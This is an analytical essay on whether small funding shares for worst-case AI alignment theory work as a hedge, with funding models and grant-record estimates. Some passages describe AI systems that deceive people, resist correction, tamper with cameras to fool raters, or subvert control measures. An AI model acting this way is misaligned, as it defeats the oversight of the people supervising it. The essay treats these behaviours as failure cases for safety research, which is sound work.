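# Do small budgets for worst-case alignment theory work as insurance?

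## What worst-case alignment theory is and why anyone would fund it as a hedge

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The phrase dates from around 2016, when a small group of researchers used it for the danger that a highly capable system would work towards an outcome nobody wanted and conceal this until people could no longer stop it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, call this original sense takeover avoidance and separate it from two that have since emerged, in which an aligned system is one that carries out its tasks reliably, or one that does not worsen social harms. These senses can conflict. For example, reducing a chatbot's false statements makes it more reliable, but a researcher worried about takeover may object because it makes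 the system more competent without changing its aims. The dispute over theory budgets is about takeover avoidance.

Researchers disagree widely about how hard that is. Most developers now train a language model, look at what it does and adjust it. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, listed in its 2025 review the assumptions that must hold for this routine to work on far stronger systems. Progress has to stay fairly smooth, and dangerous capabilities have to be harder to reach than alignment. Training must not produce a hidden optimiser with aims of its own, it must be difficult for a model to deceive successfully on its first attempt, and the model has to learn concepts roughly like human ones. Nobody can yet check these assumptions on far stronger systems, because none exist.

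Worst-case alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual research that seeks methods that hold even if AI systems behave as badly as the stated assumptions allow. The case for funding it depends on whether a funder expects current empirical methods to suffice for highly capable AI (the easy world) or to fail (the hard world). This split is a simplification, and Arb Research puts a "pessimistic" case between its optimistic and worst ones. A funder who expects the easy world will put most of the money into work on existing models. For that funder, a theory grant is a hedge because it is valuable mainly if the expectation is wrong. For a funder who expects the hard world, the same grant is the main bet.

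### Christiano's method

Computer scientists often want an algorithm to work on every possible input, including the worst one. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, applied this standard to alignment in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists correction. He wants to find training algorithms, competitive with ordinary ones, for which "we can't tell any plausible story about how they lead to egregious misalignment". He proposes an algorithm, looks for any plausible story in which it fails, revises the algorithm if he finds one, and then repeats the process. A single such story is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely it is.

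He starts from a simple design in which an AI receives camera footage, predicts the video that each possible plan would produce, and picks the plan whose video human raters like best. This design fails if the AI understands events better than the raters do and its search finds a plan that tampers with the cameras to show fake footage that the raters like. He then revises the design by giving the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. The revision also fails if the AI learned its model of the physical world through a training process too large to break into pieces that an assistant could handle.

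A third design searches only for world models that a person can understand. Christiano's first failure story for this design did not work because it required the AI to simulate physics in full detail, including the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He revised the story to use a coarser model that people would still find alien, and concluded that the revised story defeats the obvious versions of the design.

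One argument for working this way is speed. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, and toy examples count because the algorithm is supposed to work on those too. The method is attractive as a hedge because a successful result would not depend on how the empirical facts about neural networks turn out. Its weakness is that it relies on judging whether a story about failure is plausible. No one can fully specify a story about the world the way a graph theorist can write down the exact graph on which an algorithm fails, and Christiano concedes that this leaves his hard cases less well grounded than a traditional theorist's.

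He put the chance of finding a strategy that survives the loop at 25–50%, and thought it about equally likely that no big theoretical insight is coming and only empirical work matters. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected applied spending to end up orders of magnitude larger than theoretical spending. So a small share for theory does not by itself show that a funder is neglecting it. Whether the share is too small depends on what theorists need to make progress.

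### What the theorists work on

**Agent foundations** is the strand that studies how idealised agents reason, decide and keep or change their goals. Standard models of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, like a person who plays a video game by pressing buttons and watching a screen. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about. In one of their examples, an agent that cares only about money and knows its own source code is offered a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get $x$, and if I take the ten I get $y$". It takes the five if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise it takes the ten.

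This looks foolproof, and it goes wrong. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose $P$ is provable. Then a long enough search finds the proof, and the agent takes the five. The first half of $P$ is now true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition always counts as true, and the agent did not take the ten. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove that much about itself. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, then supplies the last step. Writing $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", it states:

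$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

So $P$ is provable outright, and an agent with enough search time always takes the five. More thinking does not help, because the reasoning contains no mistake. Nobody trains language models to choose by proof search, so the example can't be used to predict how current products behave. But it shows that an obvious definition of "what would happen if I acted otherwise" fails for an agent that knows itself well. Demski and Garrabrant know of no satisfactory replacement.

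**Complexity theory**, the study of how much computation a problem takes, is used to study whether a weak judge can check the answer of a much stronger system. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposite answers. They narrow their dispute to smaller and smaller sub-claims until the judge, a person or a weaker model, can check one. The later history, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), resembles Christiano's loop carried out with theorems. Irving's guarantee held for debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020 Barnes pointed out that it fails when the two are equally strong but limited, because the dishonest side can make an argument so tangled that the honest side can't find the error. A 2024 protocol fixed this for a restricted class of problems. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen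 and colleagues, extended the fix to more of the problems that can be repeatedly broken into parts, provided, roughly, that small errors in the parts don't greatly change the overall answer.

Experiments with real language models offer some evidence that debate helps certain weak judges, but the proofs about debate still allow some dishonesty. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that such protocols secure honesty in a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of cases, where $\varepsilon$ is a small error rate. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, a system that makes a million decisions could still be dishonest in a thousand of them, and in some settings one dishonest decision is enough to cause large-scale harm.

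**Learning theory** is the study of what training makes a network likely to learn. A training set fixes behaviour only on the examples it contains, and infinitely many functions agree on those examples and differ elsewhere. Suppose a function $f$ is honest everywhere, and a function $g$ is honest on every training example but deceptive after release. If $f(x)=g(x)$ for each training example $x$, both get the same score, so nobody can tell from the score which one the network has learned. Which one it learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency towards some solutions that comes from the network's architecture, the optimiser and the data schedule. AISI complains that most explanations of such failures are made after the fact, and wants theories that could have predicted them. One candidate is singular learning theory, which measures how complex the network's current solution is. It is not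 yet known whether changes in that measure can predict a change in a model's honesty.

ARC mainly works on **heuristic arguments**, which are aimed at rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million inputs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one ARC researcher, describes the alternative of estimating the probability from the model's internal computation, without observing any catastrophic samples.

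His illustration comes from number theory. Score each whole number up to $2^{30}$ (about a billion) as $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose a check of 1,000 numbers finds 540 scores of $+1$ and 460 of $-1$. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of $80/1000 = 0.08$, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. ARC's kind of estimate starts with zero for every number, since there is no reason to favour either sign, and each check replaces the zero for that number alone. This gives $80/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000007. The rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, which is sensible for a network that training may have shaped to look good to its testers.

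ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling for simple neural networks, on average over possible settings of their weights. But training puts structure into the weights, and an estimator for trained networks has to account for that structure. The researcher admits that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example in this part of the agenda.

### How empirical work differs

Empirical alignment researchers train, test or inspect existing AI models, and they can see when an experiment fails. Theorists get only some of this kind of correction. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from conceptual research, which is much harder to judge. Worst-case theory involves both kinds. Anyone with the training can check a debate theorem or the five-and-ten proof, but whether either one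 captures the danger that a real system would pose is a conceptual judgement, and a funder has to make it with little feedback.

Some research starts from pessimistic assumptions but is empirical rather than theoretical. Researchers in AI control, for instance, suppose that early powerful systems are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, then test protocols for getting useful work out of them anyway. A funder could reasonably include this work on a near-worst case in a hedge, but it does not belong in a count of theory projects.

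### Two ways to count theory

The narrow count includes only agent foundations. The broad count adds learning theory, complexity theory, heuristic arguments and formal guarantees. Researchers working on formal guarantees try to get an AI system to produce code or plans along with quantified assurance that they meet a written safety specification. The theory share is the fraction of safety money or staff that goes to the work included in either count.

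Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a census of safety organisations, shows how much the count depends on the definition. He estimates 620 full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full-time work) in technical AI safety. Three active groups are labelled "agent foundations": Dovetail Research with 5 FTE, CORAL with 2 and Orthogonal with 1. Together they have 8, or 1.3% of the total. Adding ARC's 4 and the one person at ARIA, a British research funding agency, under "provably safe AI" gives a broad count, based on his labels, of 13, or 2.1%.

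Timaeus, a group of 8, uses singular learning theory to study how structure forms in a network during training. AISI treats singular learning theory as part of learning theory, which would put Timaeus in the broad count. McAleese files the group under interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and Arb Research places this kind of work there too. Both choices are defensible, but moving Timaeus raises the broad count from 13 people to 21 and the share from 2.1% to 3.4%. The group is as large as the whole narrow count. The census also gives each organisation a single label, so it counts any theorists among AISI's 50 staff under "evals", the testing of models. A percentage for theory's share therefore means little unless its author says which count it uses and how borderline groups were classified.

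The share is small on any of these counts, and people disagree about whether so little can work as insurance. Critics say the sums have been too small to protect anyone if alignment turns out to be hard, and that token grants do little more than make a funder appear hedged. Optimists about alignment reply that capable researchers are scarce, and that each one who takes up theory may be one fewer working on existing models. A larger theory budget could then weaken safety if alignment turns out to be easier, which they consider more likely.

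## When a small research budget can work as insurance

The critics' argument combines two complaints, that the budget is too small and that it reassures funders anyway. A token grant could be worse than an obvious gap if it lets funders believe they are covered. The combined argument is a reconstruction, because the people who come closest to making it each make only one of the complaints.

Researchers from AISI and Timaeus launched the nonprofit Resolution in June 2026. They write that several nonprofits work on alignment theory but that none has yet affected how developers build the most capable models. They argue that changing this within two or three years would take engineering on a scale that small nonprofits find hard to reach. They were trying to raise $100–150M at the time, so they had an interest in this conclusion. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, also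 called Resolution's plans a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets".

On reassurance, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) write in *PSA* that people often wrongly assume a large fraction of AI safety researchers work on aligning superintelligent systems. They don't accuse any funder or say whether having so few is a mistake. Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that waiting for a solution to alignment "risks delaying measures that are already needed". That concern applies equally to all alignment research, whatever its budget.

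### How a grant differs from a policy

Funding alignment research can at most raise the chance that a working method exists when developers need one. The funder pays before anyone knows whether alignment is hard, and is owed nothing if it is. A homeowner with fire insurance, by contrast, knows roughly what the policy is worth, because the contract specifies the loss and the payout, and the money arrives after the fire, when it is still useful. Half the premium also buys about half the cover, because the insurer spreads the risk over many homes.

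A research hedge therefore has to meet three conditions that an insurance contract takes care of.

The first condition is relevance. Unlike an insurance policy, a grant comes with no contract that pays out when the loss occurs, so the research itself has to address whatever would make alignment hard in the worst case. A theorem about idealised agents can be correct and still be no help with trained neural networks. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy raised this doubt about one agent-foundations programme in 2017.

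Second, because no insurer pools the risk, half the budget may buy much more or much less than half the protection.

Third, the method must be ready before developers build a dangerous system, and it must not make training so expensive that they decline to use it. That is why Christiano asks for algorithms that can compete with ordinary ones.

A research programme protects people only if it works on the right problem, solves it, and gets the solution to developers in time, so a shortfall on any of these reduces the value of the other two. If each step has a 50% chance of success once the previous steps have succeeded, the chance that the programme protects anyone is one in eight. That could still be worth funding, because partial protection has value. The argument that small budgets are useless needs the stronger claim that cutting a budget reduces the chance of success by a much larger proportion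 than it reduces spending.

### Diminishing returns or a threshold

A small programme gives a funder a good part of the benefit of a large one if the first dollars produce most of that benefit, but it gives almost none if a programme achieves little until it passes some minimum size.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed in 2014 how both assumptions can describe the same problem. In his model a problem has a difficulty $D$. Researchers who spend less than $D$ get nothing, and researchers who spend $D$ solve it, so every problem has a threshold. But a funder who doesn't know $D$ even to within a factor of ten can't tell which dollar will cross it. Suppose $D$ lies somewhere between a lowest plausible value $x$ and a highest plausible value $y$, and is equally likely to fall in any doubling along the way. The chance that total spending of $z$ solves the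 problem is then

$$P(z)=\frac{\log(z/x)}{\log(y/x)}$$

Suppose a theory problem could cost anywhere from $10M to $10B to solve, with each tenfold range equally likely. Total spending of $100M then gives a one-in-three chance of solving it, and $1B gives a two-in-three chance. Each doubling adds about ten percentage points, so early dollars raise the chance of success far more than later ones, even though the problem is solved only once spending reaches a certain amount.

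A whole field can show the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt considers a field of many separate problems that vary widely in difficulty, where harder problems are not generally more valuable. If researchers solve the easy ones first, each doubling of resources yields about the same benefit. He found some historical support for this. Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries had accumulated at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially, and approvals of new drugs in the United States followed a similar course. Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, a budget 15% as large as another yields 39% as much. Cotton-Barratt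 acknowledges that counting contributors is a rough way to measure progress.

Worst-case theory could easily be an exception. The argument about fields fails if one discovery is worth far more than the next best, as a full solution to alignment would be. The formula for a single problem fails if part of the work has a known cost. Suppose that bringing any theoretical idea into a frontier model takes $50M of engineering. Then no budget below $50M can succeed, however little the idea cost. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects more generally that the usual explanation of diminishing returns supposes from the start that some lines of research are vastly more promising than others, and so to a large extent "assumes the conclusion".

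Results so far suggest that finding ideas takes fewer resources than getting them into use. Small groups proved the debate theorems, and ARC, which McAleese counted at four people in 2025, has an algorithm that beats sampling on simple networks. Neither the theorems nor the algorithm has yet become a tool that developers rely on. Resolution's founders add that if superintelligence is only a few years away, separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would manage very few exchanges before it arrives. This is plausible, but they made the prediction while starting a large organisation. Diminishing returns seem more plausible for finding ideas, while getting them into use seems more likely to require funding above some threshold.

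### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A field has $500M to spend and gives theory either $15M or $100M of it. The hard world has a probability of 0.3, and only theory helps there. Let $b$ be the theory budget in millions of dollars. With diminishing returns, theory's chance of success in the hard world is

$$S(b)=0.1\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{b}{10}\right)$$

which is close to the case above, where the difficulty might be anything from $10M to $10B. With a threshold, it is

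$$S(b)=0.4\,\frac{b^2}{b^2+2500}$$

This second curve rises slowly at first and then steeply. It reaches half its maximum at $50M and never goes above 40%, so even unlimited money leaves a 60% chance of failure.

| | Diminishing returns | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the hard world with $15M | 13% | 3.3% |
| Success in the hard world with $100M | 35% | 32% |
| Small budget's protection as a share of the large one's | 38% | 10% |
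| Largest easy-world loss worth accepting for the extra $85M, if the hard world has probability 0.1 | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |
| The same, if it has probability 0.3 | 9.2 points | 12.3 points |
| The same, if it has probability 0.5 | 21.4 points | 28.7 points |

The small budget costs 15% as much as the large one. If returns diminish, it buys 38% of the large budget's protection, which is good value but far from full cover. If there is a threshold, it buys 10%, which is less protection per dollar than the large budget provides. The critics' complaint about size is therefore right if there is a threshold, but mostly wrong if returns diminish.

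The lower rows show when it pays to move the extra $85M into theory. Let $p$ be the probability of the hard world, $G$ the gain in theory's chance of success there, and $L$ the fall in the chance of success in the easy world, where other safety work loses the money. $L$ also includes displacement, the loss when a researcher does theory instead of other safety work. The move pays if

$$pG>(1-p)L, \quad\text{or}\quad L<\frac{p}{1-p}\,G$$

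If research has diminishing returns, the move raises success in the hard world by $G = 21.4$ points. When the probability of the hard world is $p = 0.3$, the move raises overall success as long as it lowers easy-world success by less than 9.2 points. If research has a threshold instead, $G$ is 28.7 points and the limit rises to 12.3 points.

Optimists want less theory because they put $p$ lower. At $p=0.1$ the limits fall to 2.4 and 3.2 points, so a modest loss to other safety work is enough to make the move a mistake. Two funders who agree on everything about theory, including its chance of success, can still want very different budgets if they disagree about $p$.

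Suppose, as one more invented assumption, that every doubling of the field's other spending adds ten points to success in the easy world. Taking $15M from that work then lowers success there by 0.4 points, and taking $100M lowers it by 3.2. For an optimist with $p=0.1$ and diminishing returns, the small theory budget is best, adding 0.9 points to the overall chance of success, against 0.6 for the large one. With a threshold, the small budget lowers the overall chance by 0.1 points and the large one raises it by 0.3. The order reverses because, with a threshold, the small budget achieves too little to make up for the money taken from other work. These margins are tiny and rest on made-up curves, but they illustrate why an optimist who believes in diminishing returns has a coherent case for a small theory budget, while one who believes in a threshold should pay for a large programme or none.

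### Small teams that can grow

In the example, the funder chooses only once. In practice, a funder can keep a small team going and expand it if alignment starts to look hard, so part of the team's value is the option to expand it later. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) lists keeping options open among the reasons for pursuing several approaches at once, along with better information and protection against a bad outcome.

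Suppose the funder starts with $15M and, if alignment is hard, has a 50% chance of finding out in time to add the other $85M and do as well as if it had spent the full amount from the start. With a threshold, the chance of success if alignment is hard rises from 3.3% to about 18%. If alignment is easy and there is no false alarm, the $85M still funds other work. This is a strong answer to the objection that the budget is too small, but only if the warning comes early and the team can expand quickly.

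Large grants can be arranged quickly. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution reports that it went from a first conversation with Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Coefficient Giving committed $108M and made another $52M conditional on hiring and the need for computing power, which lets it expand the programme in steps. Some of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, which had eight people in McAleese's census, so a small theory group did become part of a much larger one.

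Hiring takes longer. Resolution aims for 40–80 FTE two years after its launch, and its founders say a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the bottlenecks in spending new money. More people also can't speed up some research, because each step depends on the one before. Nate Soares called this serial work the real bottleneck in alignment in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). If he is right, a funder who waits for a warning can't make up the lost years by spending more later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt gives a different reason to start early. He expects more people to work on such risks later, so with diminishing returns an early researcher is worth more than a late one. Both arguments favour starting theory early, even on a small budget, but neither supports keeping the budget small until the danger is obvious.

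Economists worked out a related case for small early projects during the Cold War. Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended running competing projects in the early, cheap stages of development when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance and did not know which design would deliver it. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out the example that Nelson published in 1961. A fighter prototype costs $10M and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is a good one, which has a 40% chance and needs another $50M and 20 months, or a poor one, which needs another $100M and 50 months. With a single prototype the expected cost in millions is

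$$10+0.4\times 50+0.6\times 100=90$$

and the expected time is 58 months. With two prototypes the chance that at least one design is good rises to 64%. The expected cost falls to $88M and the time to 50.8 months, so the second prototype more than pays for itself.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in sequence, and stopping at the first good one, costs only $80.4M on average but takes 65.7 months. So parallel work mainly saves time. This favours parallel work on alignment if superintelligence may be close, because a cheaper sequential programme could finish too late to protect anyone.

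Alignment theory fits the rest of the example less well. Nelson's Air Force learns after 20 months which kind of design it has, and in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* the case for parallel work depends on early stages reducing uncertainty substantially. A theory funder may learn much less from a small grant, because whether a proof captures the real danger is a matter of judgement. Even the poor aircraft design eventually flies, whereas every approach to alignment could fail. The most famous parallel programme was also expensive. American officials backed five ways of producing material for the atomic bomb, expected each to cost about $100M, and carried four of them into production.

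AE Studio, a company that supports neglected approaches to alignment, makes a similar argument today that no single approach is likely to succeed, but a funder who backs many has a much better chance of finding one that does. The argument depends on the approaches failing for different reasons. Ten independent approaches with a 3% chance each give a 26% chance that at least one works. Suppose instead that all ten rely on the same assumption about neural networks, which has a 10% chance of being true, and that each approach has a 30% chance of working if it is. Each still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 10%. A funder who wants a hedge should therefore care as much about how different the grants are as how many there are.

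### Whether theory would fail at any scale

Some people doubt that any amount of theory would help in the hard world, and Großmann gives a mathematical version of this doubt. For simple networks, deciding whether an alignment property holds on every input is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all cases. For architectures powerful enough to run any program, no method can decide it in all cases. Testing finitely many inputs can't generally certify the property either. Großmann concludes that general guarantees are out of reach for systems that operate in an open-ended world.

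These results rule out a single procedure that certifies every system. Researchers may still be able to design one particular system together with a proof about it, just as programmers can prove some software correct even though no procedure can check all programs. Großmann accepts that such results do not rule out success in restricted settings. Worst-case theorists usually want a guarantee of this restricted kind, for one training method under stated assumptions. The impossibility theorems do not show whether those assumptions would hold for a real superintelligent system, which is the harder question.

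A less formal version of the doubt, which can't be dismissed, is that the obstacles that stop experimenters would stop theorists too. If trained networks turn out to be too complex to understand, they may also be too complex for anyone to prove much about. A comparison from Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* helps show how much this matters. A lobbyist might put even odds on a bill because the council members are undecided, or because the mayor has already settled the matter and the lobbyist doesn't know which way. Lobbying is probably worth more in the first case. Theory resembles the second case in that a workable method either exists or doesn't, though nobody knows which, and the first in that finding one in time depends partly on spending.

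A funder can allow for this by multiplying theory's chance of success by the probability that a workable method exists, if the curves do not already include it. At 50%, the limits in the worked example fall from 9.2 and 12.3 points to 4.6 and 6.1. The small budget still provides 38% or 10% of the large one's protection, because the doubt reduces both by the same proportion. So the objection is a reason to spend less on theory, but not evidence that a small budget is adequate. Someone certain that theory can't work has no reason to fund it as a hedge.

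The lack of a solution so far only weakly supports that certainty. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the problem can be solved and that, if it can, the cost lies between $10M and $10B as before. After $100M of unsuccessful research, the funder should lower the 50% only to 40%, because most of the plausible cost range is still untested.

Thinking that a problem is very hard can justify a larger budget. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* describes two people who disagree about a risk. Person A's estimate of what each extra worker achieves is ten times person B's, but B probably wants to invest about 10,000 times as much, because A expects the useful work to run out early. This reasoning doesn't apply if a problem has no solution. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of teleportation, which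 nobody researches because it might be physically impossible.

Theory could also be useful without producing an alignment method. If Resolution's founders find only obstacles, they want to publish those, since strong evidence that alignment is hard would be a reason to act differently. A small team might manage this, because one counterexample can be enough to show that a proposal fails. But such evidence protects people only if developers or governments act on it, for example by delaying a system.

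### What would show false reassurance

A small theory budget does net harm if it reassures a funder into dropping a protection that would have helped more. In the worked example with a threshold, $15M adds 3.3 points to the chance of success in the hard world. Suppose slowing AI development also helps there, and a funder who feels covered by the theory grant cancels work on it that would have added five points. The grant has then left the world less safe. With diminishing returns, the same grant adds 13 points, so it would do net harm only if the funder cancelled work worth more than 13 points.

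To show false reassurance, a critic would need evidence that a particular funder believed its theory grants gave more protection than they did, and that it acted on this belief. Grant memos or board papers could provide this evidence if they cited theory grants as a reason to turn down other proposals for the hard world. A funder's own estimate of how much protection its grants provide could also help, if it were higher than estimates from people with no stake in them. Another sign would be funders raising their theory budgets, or paying for other precautions, after someone pointed out how small the sums were. A small budget is not itself evidence of false reassurance, because the funder may know that it has bought very little protection.

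The evidence in *PSA* falls well short of this. Nguyen and Barnett wrote it after talking to one person who assumed that much of the safety community worked directly on aligning superintelligence. This is a single anecdote, and the person may not have been a funder or made any decision based on that assumption. Some people who replied also disputed the count. One of them estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work and argued that gradual progress on current models helps with later ones. If that is right, someone who believes many people work on the problem is less mistaken than the post implies.

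Großmann's warning about delay is also a prediction, with no example of a government or company that put off a precaution because theorists were working on the problem. If the effect is real, it should get worse as budgets grow, since a $160M programme gives a complacent official a much better excuse for delay than a few small grants. Resolution's founders say that all of their bets could fail and that automated research may not work in time, so a funder who reads this and still feels insured is ignoring their warning.

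## What grant records show about theory's share of the money

Calculating theory's share of AI safety spending requires a total for theory grants. Funders publish many of their grants but seldom mark which ones pay for theory. Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving's name until November 2025) filed a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for "Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory" under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". The same heading covers a leadership training programme and work on AI benchmarks at SecureBio, a biosecurity group. The Texas grant belongs in the broad count of theory grants because its title names a branch of theory. Many other grants are titled only "General Support", so readers can't tell from the title what the recipient will study.

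The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* covers 11 projects that share more than $5M. The forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. None of these subjects is alignment theory, so a fair first guess is that theory received none of the money.

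### Sorting grants by research area

One researcher has tried to sort the field's grants from 2005 to June 2026 by research area. The dataset has 79 itemised entries worth $763.6M, and the researcher assigned $680.0M of this to research areas. The other $83.6M consists of bundles of technical safety grants that the researcher did not split, plus one grant for AI capabilities.

Field-building (training programmes, regranting funds and similar infrastructure) accounts for $326.1M of the assigned money, evaluations for $96.7M and interpretability for $1.04M. That leaves $256.2M for all other areas, including agent foundations, governance and AI control. If theory is counted narrowly, as agent foundations alone, its share must therefore be below 38% of the assigned money, a limit far too high to show whether the share is small.

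Even an exact figure for agent foundations would be hard to trust, because the dataset undercounts interpretability grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, updated January 2025) lists a $2.6M grant from Open Philanthropy to the research group EleutherAI in November 2023 for "Interpretability Research". That grant alone is two and a half times the dataset's total for interpretability over more than twenty years, so it is either missing or filed under another heading. An error of that size could easily multiply or erase the figure for a field as small as agent foundations.

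Sorting grants by recipient is also unreliable. McAleese's examples include $325,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to ARC in 2023. Sorting by recipient would count this grant as theory, but the money was for ARC's evaluations team, which tested AI models and later became the separate organisation METR. Theory funding is just as likely to be counted as experimental work when a theorist works at a university centre or a company whose other staff run experiments.

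The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes the investor Jaan Tallinn's money, accounts for $144.0M of the dataset. The researcher entered SFF's yearly totals, which include grants unrelated to AI. A separate breakdown of SFF's 2025 grants gives an idea of how much of the money these make up. It assigns one or two cause areas to each of 89 organisations, based on their websites. Organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2M, or $30.6M when the full grants of all organisations that did some AI work are included. The midpoint, $29.4M, is 86% of the $34.2M that SFF allocated. Most of the rest went to biosecurity and other causes, such as longevity and fertility.

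This breakdown has no category narrower than "AI", so it doesn't show theory's share. Its method would work well for theory, though. A low estimate would include only grants to groups that do nothing but theory, and a high estimate would add all grants to groups that do some. For AI as a whole, the two estimates are only $2.5M apart, because most of SFF's grantees work on AI and little else. The gap for theory would probably be proportionally much wider, because so much theory is done in organisations that also do other work.

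Someone could apply the method to Trace, a much larger database that the funding platform Manifund built in 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, it tracks $2.8B of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants going back to 2003. The 79-entry dataset totals about 27% of that sum. Trace sorts grants by cause area, but Manifund warns that an AI assigned most of the labels and that they may be inaccurate. Manifund also guesses the donations of funders that do not report them. To estimate theory's share carefully, a person would have to read the grants, which anyone can download.

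### Government programmes in the broad count

Governments supply much of the money in the 79-entry dataset from 2023 onwards, and two British programmes make a large difference to the broad count. ARIA has $74M for Safeguarded AI, a programme that pursues formal guarantees. The entry for AISI, $159M, includes about $34M for the Alignment Project, a pooled fund for alignment research that supports theory among other things. If all of this counted as theory, the broad share would be at least

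$$\frac{74+34}{763.6}=14.1\%$$

Not all of the two programmes' money should count as spending on theory. Both also fund other work, and the figures are announced budgets, so some of the money may not have reached any researcher. Counting half of it puts theory's share at 7.1%.

Both results are well above the 2.1% that McAleese's staff census gives for the broad count, partly because ARIA's budget pays researchers at other institutions, many of whom would not appear in a list of AI safety organisations. A programme's share of funding can therefore differ from its share of staff even if both are measured correctly.

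### A calculation from McAleese's totals

McAleese does not divide safety money by research area either, but he names enough grants for a rough calculation. Up to about 2024, he counts $336M from Open Philanthropy, $53M from SFF and about $10M from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects. He adds about $32M from the FTX Future Fund, which closed in November 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. Together the four funds gave $431M. He left Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund out of his yearly comparison to avoid counting them twice.

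The clearest theory grant among his examples is $1.5M from the FTX Future Fund to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for "Alignment theory research". That is 4.7% of what the fund gave to AI safety between February and August 2022. Some recipients later had to return money in the bankruptcy, so both numbers may overstate what researchers could spend.

Much larger sums came from individual donors. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6M to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation where agent foundations began, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $4M. Together, these gifts equalled about a quarter of the $81.7M that Open Philanthropy gave to technical safety that year. They also make up 93% of the theory money in McAleese's examples, so a search of only large funders' databases would have missed most of it.

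Adding the two gifts to the four funds gives a total of $450.6M. The narrow share, with the gifts alone as theory, is

$$\frac{15.6+4}{450.6}=4.3\%$$

and Levine's grant brings the broad share to 4.7%.

These figures could be too low. Open Philanthropy supported both MIRI and ARC, and the $336M includes that money without labeling it. Every $10M of unlabeled theory grants would add 2.2 percentage points. The figures probably also miss work by university mathematicians. McAleese's best guess is that academics do about $1M of AI safety research a year without help from these funders, but his model gives a range of $220,000 to $64M. Complexity theory and learning theory are ordinary academic subjects, so a professor on a state research grant could prove something useful for alignment without appearing in any record of safety funding.

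Other considerations would lower the figures. MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, and it may have spent whatever remained of the gifts on that work instead. McAleese also left out a $665M cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Including it would cut the broad share to 1.9%, because it more than doubles the total and adds no identifiable funding for theory.

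AI companies' own spending is the most important omission. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture had between 25 and 95 people on their safety teams. He multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover benefits, offices and other costs. His estimate was $32M a year, with a range of $19M to $54M, which he thought conservative because companies spend more than nonprofits on computing power. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $80M to AI safety. If company spending was the same proportion of these funders' grants in other years, and none of it went to theory, the broad share falls from 4.7% to 3.3% and the narrow share from 4.3% to 3.1%.

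| Record | Counted as theory | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's four funds and two gifts, narrow count | $19.6M | $450.6M | 4.3% |
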